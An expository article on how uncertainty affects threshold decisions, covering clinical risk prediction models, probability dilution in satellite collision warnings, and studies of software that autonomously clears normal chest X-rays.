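People who are rare in the data usually get the least stable predictions. In *Effective sample size*, Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023) used data on 1,214 patients from the heart-attack trial, only 28 of whom arrived at hospital in shock, a state of dangerously poor circulation. One more death among those 28 would raise their observed death rate by 3.6 percentage points, but would raise the rate for the whole sample by only 0.08 points. Shock is also a strong predictor of death, so the model has the least evidence about some of the patients in the greatest danger. Sparse data can also affect social groups unequally. Riley and colleagues cite a model of acute care after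 chemotherapy whose predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for any other ethnic group.

### How many similar patients stand behind a prediction

Thomassen and colleagues express this uncertainty as an *effective sample size*: the number of patients with the same characteristics whose observed death rate would be as uncertain as the prediction. If each of N such patients dies with probability p, the variance of their observed death rate is p(1 − p)/N. Setting this equal to V, the variance of the prediction, gives

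N = p(1 − p)/V.

We can estimate V from the bootstrap interval, which is 0.50 wide for the patient with a risk of 0.24. A 95% interval is about four standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation is about 0.125, V is about 0.0156, and N is roughly 12. The calculation is crude because the interval is lopsided, but the answer is plausible. If 3 of 12 patients had died, the standard 95% interval for their death rate would have a similar width, running from 5% to 57%. Although the model learned from 500 patients, its estimate for this one is about as uncertain as a death rate observed in 12.

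Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025) extended the measure to machine-learning models in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*. They trained five kinds of model on the trial's 23,034 American patients, using the same list of characteristics for each model.

| Model | Median effective sample size | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 | 63,125 |
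| Elastic net (logistic regression with weights pulled towards zero) | 1,930 | 59 | 6,299 |
| XGBoost (many small decision trees added together) | 353 | 3 | 2,595 |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 | 942 |
| Random forest (many large decision trees averaged) | 4 | 1 | 1,643 |

On the 17,796 patients from other countries, all five models were almost equally good at giving higher risks to the patients who died, so that measure gave little reason to prefer one model to another. For a patient with a 7% risk, however, the prediction has a standard deviation of half a percentage point if the effective sample size is 2,532, and 13 percentage points if it is 4. More flexible models need more data to make each prediction precise. The method was slightly less accurate in simulations for the tree models and the neural network, so their exact figures are less certain than those for the two regressions.

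A large effective sample size can also mislead. The 63,125 in the table is nearly three times the number of patients in the data, and values like this occurred only at extremely low predicted risks. In a logistic regression the formula becomes N = 1/(V_L × p(1 − p)), where V_L is the variance of L. As a patient's characteristics move away from the average, V_L grows with the square of the distance, but p(1 − p) eventually shrinks exponentially, so N first falls and then rises without limit. A prediction for an unfamiliar patient can therefore appear to have a lot of evidence behind it, much as ReLU networks assign high confidence to inputs far from their training data. Thomassen and colleagues find this counterintuitive but defensible if the model is correct, though that is hardest to check where there are no patients.

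A developer can also raise the effective sample size by making the model worse. Removing shock as a predictor, for example, sharply raises the effective sample size for patients in shock, because the model then pools them with everyone else of the same age. Their predictions become more stable, but they reflect the average risk for that age group instead of the risk for patients in shock.

### Whether a decision needs more than the mean

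Some statisticians argue that none of this should affect what a doctor does. Suppose the plausible values for a patient's risk are p_1, p_2 and so on, with weights w_1, w_2 and so on that add up to one. If an untreated case causes harm H, the expected harm of not treating is

w_1 × p_1 × H + w_2 × p_2 × H + … = H × (mean of p).

The spread of the possible risks doesn't affect the expected harm. A patient whose risk is certainly 24% has the same expected harm as one whose risk might be anything from 8% to 58%, with a mean of 24%, so the same threshold applies to both. This is the strict Bayesian view that Gärdenfors and Sahlin rejected in the case of Miss Julie's tennis bets. For a single choice between treating and not treating, with harms that add up, the arithmetic is hard to fault. Often the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold anyway, as it does here if doctors treat everyone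 whose risk is above 2%.

There is also a practical objection to putting intervals around predicted probabilities. In their textbook *Medical Risk Prediction Models*, Gerds and Kattan argue that these intervals are of limited use because of how people interpret them. A patient told that 30 of 100 similar people will die within five years already faces uncertainty about who those 30 will be. An interval adds uncertainty about the number itself. Thomassen and colleagues cite studies in which intervals had little effect on how patients perceived their risk but made some of them more worried.

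Patients who advised Riley and colleagues mostly said they would want to know the interval around a prediction. One member of a group for people with Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant's figure of a "70% chance of survival" and thought that an interval might have led to different treatment. The same person accepted that some families would prefer not to have the information. Members of advisory groups are probably more interested in such details than most patients, and people who want an interval may not understand it. Riley and colleagues want developers to report intervals so that doctors, regulators and reviewers can judge the model, but they don't recommend showing them to every patient. This position is compatible with much of the practical objection. Few tools report intervals at present. For an example patient with a brain injury, the CRASH calculator gives a 59% risk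 of death or severe disability with an interval from 48% to 69%, while a rival called IMPACT gives only a single figure.

### When uncertainty moves the estimate

Riley and colleagues also argue that uncertainty can change the mean. In their example, a man will have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer is at least 0.05. The fitted equation gives 0.051, so he should have the biopsy, but the bootstrap distribution of his risk has a mean of 0.047, which would rule it out.

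This fall is surprising because the curve that turns L into a probability bends upwards at low risks, so uncertainty about L should raise the mean. If L is equally likely to be −4 or −2, the risks are 1.8% and 11.9%, with a mean of 6.9%, whereas an L of −3 gives 4.7%. The fall must have another cause. The median of the man's distribution is 0.043, so more than half of the bootstrap models gave him a lower risk than the original model did.

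Classical statisticians would treat that as a sign of bias. If rebuilding the model from resampled data lowers the estimate by 0.004 on average, building the original model from a sample of the population probably lowered it by about as much. The standard correction would therefore add 0.004 to the original estimate, giving 0.055, and the man should have the biopsy after all. Riley and colleagues instead read the bootstrap distribution as a set of plausible values for the risk, as a Bayesian would, which makes 0.047 the right figure. The example shows that how we treat uncertainty can change a decision near a threshold, but whether the man should have the biopsy depends on which reading we use.

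The choice makes little difference to the expected harm in this case. A threshold of 0.05 implies that a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as a biopsy. At a risk of 0.047, the expected harm of skipping the biopsy is therefore equal to 0.94 biopsies, compared with 1 for having it. Both sides would also act on a mean and disagree only about how to calculate it, so the argument doesn't weaken the case for using the mean. Larger shifts are possible elsewhere, such as in satellite tracking, where poor data can produce a very low probability of collision.

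### When more information is worth having

The better argument for the interval is that a doctor or a health service often has options other than acting at once. Suppose a check carries a loss of 5 and a missed case a loss of 100, so a check is worthwhile when the risk is above 5%. Two patients each have a mean risk of 4%. The first patient's risk is between 3.5% and 4.5%, while the second's is equally likely to be 1% or 7%.

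On present evidence, neither patient should have the check, and the expected harm is 4 for each. Learning the first patient's exact risk would change nothing. If the second patient's risk turned out to be 1%, there would still be no check, and the expected harm would be 1. If it turned out to be 7%, the check would be worthwhile, and the expected harm would be 5. These two harms average 3, so more information could reduce the second patient's expected harm by up to 1.

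Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson (2021), in *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, did this calculation for a whole model, using the same heart-attack data. They measured *net benefit*, which counts the patients treated who would otherwise have been missed and subtracts a penalty for unnecessary treatment:

net benefit = share of true positives − share of false positives × t/(1 − t),

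where t is the threshold. At their threshold of 2%, one true positive makes up for 49 false positives. With a model built from 1,000 patients, the net benefit was 0.0484, compared with 0.0478 for simply treating everyone. A model with the correct weights would have reached 0.0489. For every 10,000 patients, then, the model gained the equivalent of 6 true positives over treating everyone, and uncertainty about the weights cost another 5. There was a 27% chance that using the model was not the best policy.

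When Sadatsafavi and colleagues used all 40,830 patients, the expected loss from uncertainty was less than a tenth of a true positive per 10,000 patients. With samples of 500, the model offered no expected gain over treating everyone or no one in more than half of the cases, although a model with the correct weights would have offered one. A team with a sample that small should collect more data before anyone uses the model.

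Sadatsafavi and colleagues treat adopting a model and doing more research as separate decisions. In theory, the first depends on the mean net benefit and the second on the value of information. They add that the two are harder to separate in practice, because people dislike causing harm more than they like achieving an equal benefit, and because a hospital that installs a model and later abandons it can't recover the cost.

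The interval is less helpful to a doctor seeing a patient. Narrowing it usually requires studying more patients, which the doctor can't arrange. The doctor can order another test, but the interval's width doesn't show whether that test is worthwhile. Even a patient whose risk is known to be exactly 4% is either ill or healthy, and a cheap, accurate test could show which. A wide interval is a better reason to set the model's estimate aside and rely on other evidence, a form of abstention, than to order a test.

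The interval matters more to someone who sets policy for many patients, because an error in one weight affects every patient it applies to. If the 2% complication rate from the first section is known exactly, 10,000 patients will have about 200 complications, give or take 30. If the rate comes from 1 case in 50, the plausible number runs from about 5 to 1,060. A hospital planning staff and beds can't treat these two situations alike, even if the mean is the same. It remains unsettled whether uncertainty about a probability should also change which treatment is best. Steyerberg (2026) lists this as a question for further research in the keynote talk *Towards Trustworthy Patient-level Predictions*.

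### What the interval leaves out

The bootstrap repeats one team's method on resamples of its data, so its interval covers only sampling variation. Barreñada and colleagues also varied the choices a team makes. They combined 33 ways of building an ovarian cancer model, six ways of measuring the data or filling in missing values, and training patients from one of three hospitals, in Leuven, Rome and Malmö. They drew 100 samples for each of the 594 combinations, which produced 59,400 models. The table compares these with the 100 models that differed only in their samples. For each patient, some models may put the risk above a 10% threshold and others below it. The rows on disagreement give the smaller group's share of the models, averaged over patients.

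| | Trained on 400 patients | Trained on 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Range of estimates, samples varied | 22 points | 4 points |
| Range of estimates, everything varied | 46 points | 39 points |
| Disagreement, samples varied | 6% | 1% |
| Disagreement, everything varied | 12% | 11% |

With 10,000 patients, an ordinary interval would have suggested that the estimates were precise to within a few points, while other reasonable choices could have moved them by tens of points. However, the ranges are wider because they include a few of the 59,400 models that were so poor that using them would have been worse than using no model. The large training sets were also synthetic, generated from about a thousand real patients. But every model used the same six characteristics, and adding or removing one would have produced more disagreement.

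That last point limits what any interval can mean for an individual. The model estimates how often the outcome occurs among people with the same recorded characteristics. Adding another characteristic to the model would put the patient in a different group with a different risk, and no single group is the right one. Barreñada and colleagues nevertheless think doctors can use such models. A policy based on a model can improve results across a population even if another model that is equally useful overall would recommend a different treatment for some of the same patients.

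Testing a model on new patients can reveal errors that don't show up in the original data. Riley and colleagues present a test of a breast cancer model on patients whose data weren't used to develop it. Among those with an estimated 20% risk of recurrence, the 95% interval for the actual rate was about 25% to 45%. The gap could be due to chance or to a difference between the two populations, which a bootstrap of the original data couldn't have revealed.

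Medical practice also changes. The results of the heart-attack trial appeared in 1993, so the large model's narrow intervals describe death rates under the treatment of that time. If hospitals now save more patients, the model's estimates are too high, and drawing more bootstrap samples from the old records won't correct them. A model can even cause such a change when doctors treat the patients it rates as high-risk.

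## Satellite collision warnings when tracking data are poor

Satellite operators get collision warnings from a calculation based on orbital physics and measurement error. The program isn't a classifier trained on labelled examples, but it leads to the same kind of decision. The operator compares a probability with a threshold to decide whether to move the satellite. In the heart-attack model, a small sample made the prediction for one patient unstable, whereas poor tracking data keep a collision probability close to zero, even when the two objects are about to collide.

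### From tracking data to a probability

Radars and other sensors measure the positions of satellites and debris with some error. Software fits an orbit to the measurements, projects both objects forward to their closest approach and estimates how far apart they will be. Most approaches are so fast that analysts can work in a flat plane at right angles to the objects' relative motion. Three distances then determine the result:

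- D is the estimated miss distance.
- R is the combined size of the objects, the sum of their radii if each is a sphere. They collide if the true miss distance is less than R.
- S is the position uncertainty, the standard deviation of the error in each direction of the plane. It usually differs between directions, but a single value keeps the arithmetic simple.

The calculation treats the true position of one object relative to the other as a bell-shaped cloud of possibilities, centred on the estimate. The collision probability is the share of the cloud that lies inside a circle of radius R. If S is several times R, the cloud is about equally dense throughout the circle, and multiplying its density by the circle's area gives

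p ≈ (R²/2S²) × exp(−D²/2S²).

### Why worse data can lower the probability

As S grows, the exponential rises towards 1 because an error as large as D becomes more plausible, but R²/2S² falls because the cloud spreads out and less of it lies in the circle. The probability therefore rises at first, peaks when S is about 0.7 times D, and then falls towards zero. Aerospace engineers call this fall *probability dilution*.

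*Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2019) gives figures for an estimated miss distance of five times the two objects' combined size. The table adds distances in metres for a combined size of 5 metres, so the estimated miss distance is always 25 metres.

| S/R | Position uncertainty | Probability of collision | Confidence in no collision |
|---|---|---|---|
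| 1.6 | 8 m | 0.0021 | 99.8% |
| 3.5 | 17.5 m | 0.0147 | 98.5% |
| 20 | 100 m | 0.0012 | 99.9% |
| 160 | 800 m | 0.00002 | 99.998% |

With an uncertainty of 8 metres, the probability is low because a 25-metre tracking error is unlikely. With an uncertainty of 800 metres, it is low because the objects could be almost anywhere within a kilometre or two of each other, and few of those positions involve a collision. Hejduk, Snow and Newman (2019), in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, compare these cases to two cars in a large car park. Someone who knows the cars are on opposite sides can be sure they aren't next to each other. Someone who knows only that both are somewhere in the car park will think they probably aren't next to each other, but might easily learn otherwise by looking.

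Poor tracking also puts a ceiling on the probability. It is highest when D is zero, which means that the best estimate is a direct hit. The share of the cloud within a distance R of its centre is then exactly

1 − exp(−R²/2S²).

When S is ten times R, this comes to 0.005. The analyst will be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites are safe, whatever the sensors measure, even if the satellites are on a collision course. Balch and colleagues write that ratios above ten are normal, because satellites are metres across and the uncertainties are usually hundreds of metres.

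They contrast this with firing a badly controlled thruster on a satellite that is certain to be hit. The random push makes the true path more variable and probably prevents the collision. Recomputing the path from worse data widens the cloud of predicted positions in the same way but does not change the satellite's actual path.

### How many real collisions a threshold catches

An operator can allow for low probabilities by setting a low threshold. Balch and colleagues tested this with a threshold of 0.00044, above which NASA's analysts at the time treated an approach as high-risk. They asked how often the calculated collision probability would exceed this threshold when two objects were on course for a head-on collision.

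The true miss distance is then zero, so the estimate D consists entirely of error, and error can only make it larger. With S at 20 times R, the average estimate for a head-on collision is a miss of about 25 times R. The quantity exp(−D²/2S²) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 in this situation. A warning requires R²/2S² times that quantity to reach the threshold T, which happens with a probability of about

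1 − 2T × S²/R²,

or never, if this is negative. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, use a version of this formula that allows for different uncertainties in different directions. The table shows the share of head-on collisions that would exceed the threshold of 0.00044 and two others that NASA uses today.

| S/R | Threshold 0.00044 | Threshold 0.0001 | Threshold 0.0000001 |
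|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.2% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 64.8% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 0% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 99.8% |

With a threshold of 0.00044, no collision can trigger a warning once the uncertainty S is more than about 34 times the combined size R. If R is 5 metres, the cut-off is about 170 metres. Lowering the threshold to 0.0001 raises the cut-off to about 71 times R. No single threshold catches the same share of collisions at every level of uncertainty.

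Morris and colleagues applied the formula to the uncertainties that NASA recorded one day before real approaches from 2021 to 2024. A threshold of 0.0001 would have caught, on average, 71% of direct hits on the Terra satellite, 70% on NOAA 20 and 39% on the Fermi space telescope. These shares are calculated, because none of the satellites was hit, and they cover only objects that sensors can track.

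### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues trace the problem to the rule that the probabilities of collision and no collision must add up to one. An analyst with poor data has little evidence that a collision will happen, and so assigns it a low probability. The remaining probability becomes confidence in safety, although there is little evidence for that either.

Their *false confidence theorem* generalises the point to any method that describes a fixed but unknown quantity by a smooth spread of probability, as most Bayesian methods do. For any confidence level and any frequency, both below 100%, and whatever the true value is, some false statement about it will receive at least that confidence at least that often.

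The proof can start with an instrument that measures a length with a standard error of 1 metre. After a measurement, the bell curve for the length is never higher than 0.4 per metre. An interval 2.5 centimetres long around the true length therefore gets a probability of at most 0.4 × 0.025, or 1%, wherever the curve is centred. The statement "the length lies outside this interval" is false, but it gets at least 99% confidence after every measurement. A shorter interval would raise that confidence further. If the curve's height varies between datasets, the same argument works with a height that the curve stays below as often as required, and an interval shortened to match.

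*Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) explains that this happens because a false statement can consist of many small possibilities, each false but none refuted, whose probabilities add up. If S is 100 times R, a circle of radius S has the area of 10,000 collision circles, and poor data can't rule out any of those other places.

The false confidence theorem proves only that affected statements exist. Balch and colleagues agree that no one would seek out the statement in their proof, which concerns an interval around an unknown true value. They answer that satellite operators can't choose their question either, and that the collision circle is so small compared with the uncertainty that its size limits its probability in the same way. *No-prior Bayes reIMagined* (2025) concedes that the theorem is trivial in a sense, but maintains that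 false confidence also affects less contrived statements. Checking whether a particular question is affected requires calculating how often the method would mislead, which the detection rates show for collisions.

### Shown to be safe, or not shown to be dangerous

Balch and colleagues propose that operators ask whether the data rule out a collision. The analyst draws an ellipsoid around each object's estimated position, large enough to contain the true position in a fixed share of repeated measurements. If the two ellipsoids are further apart than the combined size of the objects, the data rule out a collision at that confidence level. If they aren't, the operator moves the satellite or gathers more tracking data. Poor data make the ellipsoids larger, which leads to more warnings. With ellipsoids that extend four standard deviations, an operator who moved the satellite after every warning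 would miss at most 0.227% of real collision courses, if the stated uncertainties are correct.

In the flat-plane version, a 95% region is a circle with a radius of 2.45 times S. In the first table's row with an uncertainty of 8 metres, the circle extends 19.6 metres from the estimate and just fails to reach the collision circle, which begins at 20 metres. In the row with 100 metres, it extends 245 metres and covers the collision circle completely. So at the 95% level the data rule out a collision in the 8-metre case but not in the 100-metre case, even though a collision is more probable in the 8-metre case (0.0021 against 0.0012).

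A low collision probability can therefore mean either that the data show a pair of objects to be safe or that the data are too poor to reveal a danger. Hejduk and colleagues, who work with NASA's collision-risk programme, accept this distinction. When the probability is below the threshold and the uncertainty is small, they call the situation safe. When the uncertainty is large enough to dilute the probability, they label the same result "No Conclusion" and write that it "cannot be taken as a warrant" of the satellite's safety. They disagree with Balch and colleagues about what an operator should do next.

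### Whether the low probability is right

From a Bayesian point of view, a low probability is reasonable here, because collisions are rare and someone who knows little about two objects should think they will probably miss. Suppose 100,000 pairs of objects each have an estimated miss distance of zero and an uncertainty of 100 times their combined size. Each pair gets a collision probability of 0.00005. If that probability is calibrated, about five of the pairs will collide, and the analyst is right to be 99.995% confident that any given pair will miss. With a warning threshold of 0.0001, the operator would receive no warning about any of the collisions.

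The probability can therefore be calibrated even if the warning system misses every collision. A Bayesian checks how many of the pairs with the same probability collide, whereas Balch and colleagues check how often the system gives a warning when a pair is going to collide.

Accepting the five collisions might even be the right decision. A threshold of 0.0001 is appropriate if a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a manoeuvre. The five collisions would then be as bad as 50,000 manoeuvres, but preventing them would take 100,000, because a satellite would have to move in every case. Dilution doesn't make satellites safer. Poor tracking lowers the probability for the few pairs that will collide and raises it for the many that won't. With perfect tracking, five of these probabilities would jump to 1 and the rest would drop to 0, so their average would stay at 0.00005.

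All of this depends on the probabilities being calibrated. Morris and colleagues show that the standard calculation implicitly assumes every possible miss, in any direction and at any distance, is equally likely before anyone looks at the tracking data. This seems reasonable over a few hundred metres for debris crossing a satellite's path at random, but they warn that having no reason to favour one miss over another doesn't make all misses equally frequent. Balch and colleagues accept that a Bayesian calculation could control the number of collisions if it started from the true frequencies of close approaches, but they doubt that anyone will know those frequencies soon.

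The available check on these probabilities is weak. Morris and colleagues combined the collision probabilities for two satellites over about three years and compared each total with the prediction of a model based on debris density. The total was about the same as the model's prediction for NOAA 20 and much higher for ICESat-2. Neither result suggests that the probabilities are too low. However, about two-thirds of NOAA 20's total came from approaches with probabilities above 0.0001, so the comparison barely tests the diluted ones.

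### The cost of needless manoeuvres

Hejduk and colleagues base their case on the drawbacks of a manoeuvre. A thruster can stick, and a scientific satellite stops collecting useful data until it is back in its normal orbit. They therefore want operators to leave a satellite alone unless the evidence justifies moving it. They would treat a diluted probability below the threshold like any other low value, because it doesn't justify a move.

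To measure the burden of more cautious rules, they examined about 11,000 close approaches involving twelve NASA satellites in 2017 and 2018, focusing on those with diluted probabilities. They compared the usual threshold of 0.0001 with two alternatives. The first, *maximum probability*, proposed by the engineer Salvatore Alfano, keeps the estimated miss distance fixed and shrinks the uncertainty until the probability peaks, then compares the peak with the threshold. The second was a version of Balch and colleagues' overlap rule with 95% regions. The table shows how many approaches would have required a manoeuvre under each rule.

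| Time before closest approach | Usual probability | Maximum probability | Overlap of 95% regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 59 | 111 | 378 |
| 2 days | 48 | 95 | 364 |
| 1 day | 33 | 75 | 335 |

One day before closest approach, the overlap rule would have required manoeuvres for 335 approaches, ten times as many as the usual rule based on collision probability. At least 302 of the 335 had probabilities below 0.0001. If those probabilities are calibrated, moving a satellite in all 302 cases would have prevented at most about 0.03 collisions on average. That many manoeuvres would make sense only if the calculated probabilities were far below the true ones.

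Maximum probability takes much less computation, but it isn't a forecast. In the example with an estimated miss of 25 metres, the maximum is the same, 0.0147, for any uncertainty above 17.5 metres, including 800 metres. Hejduk and colleagues point out that new tracking usually changes the estimated miss distance as well as the uncertainty, so the method's main assumption rarely holds. The method can still help sort diluted cases. In one of their examples, the probability rises from 0.0000000063 to a maximum of 0.0000046, still below the threshold. In another, it rises from 0.00000069 to 0.00046, above the threshold.

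The second argument Hejduk and colleagues make is about debris that nobody can track. They cite an estimate of about 500,000 pieces of at least one centimetre, large enough to end most missions, when the catalogue held only about 22,000 objects. Operators accept some 95% of the collision risk simply by launching, so Hejduk and colleagues see no reason to act on ambiguous data about the rest. A new radar was about to start work, and it would add many small, poorly tracked objects to the catalogue without increasing the danger. Balch and colleagues call this attitude an "ill-advised tolerance to blind risk".

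The comparison with untracked debris is the weaker of the two arguments. Operators accept the risk from untracked debris because they can do nothing about it, but a manoeuvre or another radar measurement could reduce the risk here. The argument from cost is much stronger, especially since a satellite may have to move a long way to escape a large region of uncertainty. But it justifies leaving the satellite where it is only until better data are available.

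### An alternative measure of confidence

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, offer a way to keep using a single number for confidence in a collision without dilution. Their *confidence distribution* resembles a Bayesian probability distribution over possible miss distances, but they construct it so that its intervals contain the true distance as often as stated. The confidence in a collision is the chance that two objects passing exactly R apart would produce an estimated miss distance at least as large as the one observed.

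In one example, R is 2, S is 2.5 and the estimated miss distance is 5. The confidence distribution gives 22% confidence in a collision, while the usual calculation gives about 5%. Cunen and colleagues also simulated 100,000 sets of measurements at each of several noise levels, with a true distance of 1.99, so that the satellites only just collide. At every noise level, the confidence distribution gave more than 95% confidence in no collision in only 5% of cases. The usual calculation gives more than 95% in every case once S is more than about 3.1 times R.

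Martin, Balch and Ferson replied that the false confidence theorem also applies to confidence distributions. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) argues that the question of whether the satellites collide is still protected from false confidence, and *Overcoming Dilution of Collision Probability in Satellite Conjunction Analysis via Confidence Distribution* (2025) adds that one can prevent dilution without eliminating every form of false confidence. These positions are compatible. A confidence distribution can still assign high confidence to a false statement, such as that the distance lies outside a tiny interval around its true value, but an operator who only needs to know whether the satellites will collide can ignore such statements.

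More seriously, this confidence can't serve as the p in p × H. When S is much larger than R, it is almost equal to exp(−D²/2S²), the second factor in the approximate formula for the collision probability. Leaving out the first factor, R²/2S², removes the dilution, but it also ignores how small the collision circle is relative to S, which is why direct hits are rare. If S is 100 times R and the estimated miss distance equals S, the confidence in a collision is 61% and the collision probability is 0.00003. An operator who mistook the 61% for the collision probability would move the satellite at once.

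The same quantity works better as a test with a known detection rate. Morris and colleagues describe a version, called a p-value, that measures how compatible the data are with a direct hit. An operator who acts whenever it exceeds 0.1 will detect 90% of direct hits at any level of uncertainty. A threshold of 0.0001 would detect 99.99%, but preliminary work at NASA suggests it would require about eight times as many manoeuvres as operators make now.

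The increase is larger in other data. Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulini and colleagues (2025) compared a similar p-value with the collision probability on about 75,000 real approaches in *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability*. The collision probability exceeded 0.0001 in 315 of them, and the p-value exceeded 0.0001 in 11,576, including all 315. Raising the p-value's threshold to 0.1 reduced its warnings to 5,246 but left out 79 of the 315. No collision occurred in these data, so the disagreements don't show which measure was wrong.

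### What operators do now

Most large organisations still use the collision probability. Hejduk and Snow, in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric* (2024), list NASA, the French and Japanese space agencies and the European Union's tracking service among the organisations that compare it with a threshold. In the August 2026 edition of its handbook, NASA (2026) recommends a manoeuvre when the probability exceeds 0.0001. NASA allows stricter methods, including that of Balch and colleagues, but considers the usual method a sustainable balance between safety and disruption.

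NASA also recommends a manoeuvre when the estimated miss distance is smaller than the combined size of the objects, whatever the probability. This covers cases where poor data indicate a direct hit but the ceiling keeps the probability below the threshold. The rule will rarely help, because large errors seldom leave the estimated miss distance that small, even when the objects are on course to collide. When S is more than 71 times R, the probability can't reach 0.0001, and fewer than one head-on collision in 10,000 would produce such an estimate.

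Before moving a satellite, analysts check whether the data are good enough to act on, because a manoeuvre based on bad data can make a collision more likely. If an operator has more warnings than it can handle, NASA suggests estimating how much debris each possible collision would create and applying a threshold about ten times more lenient to those that would create little. This adds H to the decision, which operators have usually based on probability alone, assuming every collision would be catastrophic.

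Operators can still monitor diluted cases without manoeuvring. NASA monitors approaches with a probability above 0.0000001, a level that 99.8% of head-on collisions would exceed even when S is 100 times R. In the data used by Elkantassi and colleagues, about one approach in eleven was above that level, compared with one in 240 above 0.0001. Satcat's *Pc dilution* describes a tool that marks cases as "Diluted" and displays the maximum probability next to the usual one, so an operator can see that a low value may be based on poor data.

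Most collision probabilities fall to a negligible level as the approach gets nearer and more tracking data arrive. But operators typically have to decide whether to move the satellite about two days ahead. Moving it earlier takes a smaller manoeuvre, while waiting allows more measurements, which may show that no manoeuvre is needed.

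## Chest X-rays cleared by software without a radiologist

Some software reports a chest X-ray as normal without a radiologist seeing the image if its confidence that the X-ray is normal is high enough. Every other X-ray goes to a radiologist as before. This process allows no second look at a cleared X-ray, whereas analysts can keep tracking a satellite that an operator has left in place because the calculated collision probability is low.

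The software can leave a cancer untreated if it wrongly clears an X-ray, but it does little harm if it wrongly flags one as abnormal, because a radiologist then reads it, as they would have without the software. Designers can therefore require very high confidence before the software clears an X-ray, and accept that it will clear fewer of them.

### How the software clears an X-ray

The software's *sensitivity* is the share of abnormal X-rays it passes on to a radiologist, and any abnormal X-rays it clears are misses. Its *specificity* is the share of normal X-rays it clears. Requiring more confidence before the software clears an X-ray raises sensitivity and lowers specificity.

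Software that clears chest X-rays often relies on a score that does not estimate the chance that the patient is healthy. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) used a program that scores ten kinds of abnormality from 0 to 100. To detect normal X-rays, they subtracted the highest of the ten scores from 100. A result of 95 means that none of the ten scores was above 5, but an abnormality of another kind may not affect the result at all. Even at a strict threshold, the program cleared an X-ray of a patient with a CT-confirmed mass at the root of the lung. Schalekamp and colleagues suspect that the program missed the mass because the closest of its ten categories covers only the upper part of the chest's central compartment.

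### The Copenhagen studies

Plesner, Müller and colleagues, in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), tested software that can report chest X-rays without a radiologist. The radiology news site AuntMinnie identified the software as ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit. The researchers ran it on X-rays of 1,529 adults, taken in January 2020 at four hospitals in and around Copenhagen. Three chest radiologists judged 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal, 617 of them critically so, and 429 normal. The study was retrospective, so the software's decisions affected no patients.

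ChestLink cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays (28%) and 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones, so its sensitivity was 99.1%. One of those 10 abnormal X-rays was critical. The hospitals' radiologists, in their original reports, had recognised only 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of the critical ones. But 7.7% of the 130 X-rays that ChestLink cleared were abnormal, so a cleared X-ray was much more likely to be abnormal than the 99.1% sensitivity might suggest.

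A second study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2024), examined where to set the threshold. It covered 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals. X-rays counted as "unremarkable" if they were normal or had only minor, predefined findings; 730 were unremarkable and 1,231 were remarkable. The table shows three possible thresholds, with the number of misses at each calculated from the sensitivity.

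| Sensitivity | Unremarkable X-rays cleared | Misses | Misses among all cleared | Misses among those just added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 | 1 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 99.0% | 344 | 12 | 3.4% | 6% |
| 98.0% | 385 | about 25 | 6% | about 24% |

The last X-rays cleared are by far the riskiest, as on the curve of error rate against coverage for photographs. Lowering sensitivity from 99.0% to 98.0% clears 41 more unremarkable X-rays and roughly doubles the misses. Plesner and colleagues set these thresholds using the same X-rays they used to measure performance, so a hospital that adopted one might not get exactly the stated sensitivity.

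### Weighting misses by severity

At the strict threshold in the Dutch study, the software cleared 314 X-rays, of which 60 (19%) were abnormal. But 45 of those 60 showed only findings of no clinical importance, such as an implanted medical device or a calcified aorta. Eleven showed something relevant, four showed something urgent, and none showed anything critical. One of the four urgent findings was a lymph node that earlier and later CT scans showed to be stable.

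Two methods with the same error rate can also cause different amounts of harm. In their second study, Plesner and colleagues set the software's threshold so that it missed 158 of 1,231 remarkable X-rays, the same number as the radiologists' reports had missed. A chest radiologist then graded each miss without knowing whether the software or the report had made it. The radiologist graded a finding as insignificant if they would mention it but expect no action, significant if some action should follow, and critical if, for example, they would phone the referring doctor at once.

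Suppose, purely for illustration, that a significant miss does 10 times as much harm as an insignificant one, and a critical miss 100 times as much.

| Grade of miss | Weight | Software | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 100 | 27 | 14 |
| Significant | 10 | 51 | 44 |
| Insignificant | 1 | 80 | 100 |
| All misses | | 158 | 158 |
| Weighted harm | | 3,290 | 1,940 |

The software's misses do 70% more harm, although the error rates are identical. Other weights that rise with severity would change the size of the gap but not its direction, because the software made more critical misses and more misses that were at least significant (78 against 58). The difference in critical misses is unlikely to be due to chance, though the numbers are small.

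In the Radiological Society of North America's 2024 press release *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays*, Plesner says the likely reason is that radiologists interpret an X-ray in light of the patient's situation, and the software doesn't. Radiologists probably also leave some trivial findings out of their reports on purpose, and this study would count those omissions as misses.

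Nobody proposes to clear X-rays at such a loose threshold. The software made no more critical misses than the reports once its sensitivity reached 95.4%, and Plesner concludes that software needs to be more sensitive than radiologists if it is to report alone. The stricter threshold cut misses by 64%, from 158 to about 57, but cut critical misses by only 48%, from 27 to about 14. About a quarter of the remaining misses were critical, compared with a sixth before. An estimate of the risk that multiplied the number of misses by a fixed average harm would therefore have been too low.

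### What a cleared X-ray means in different populations

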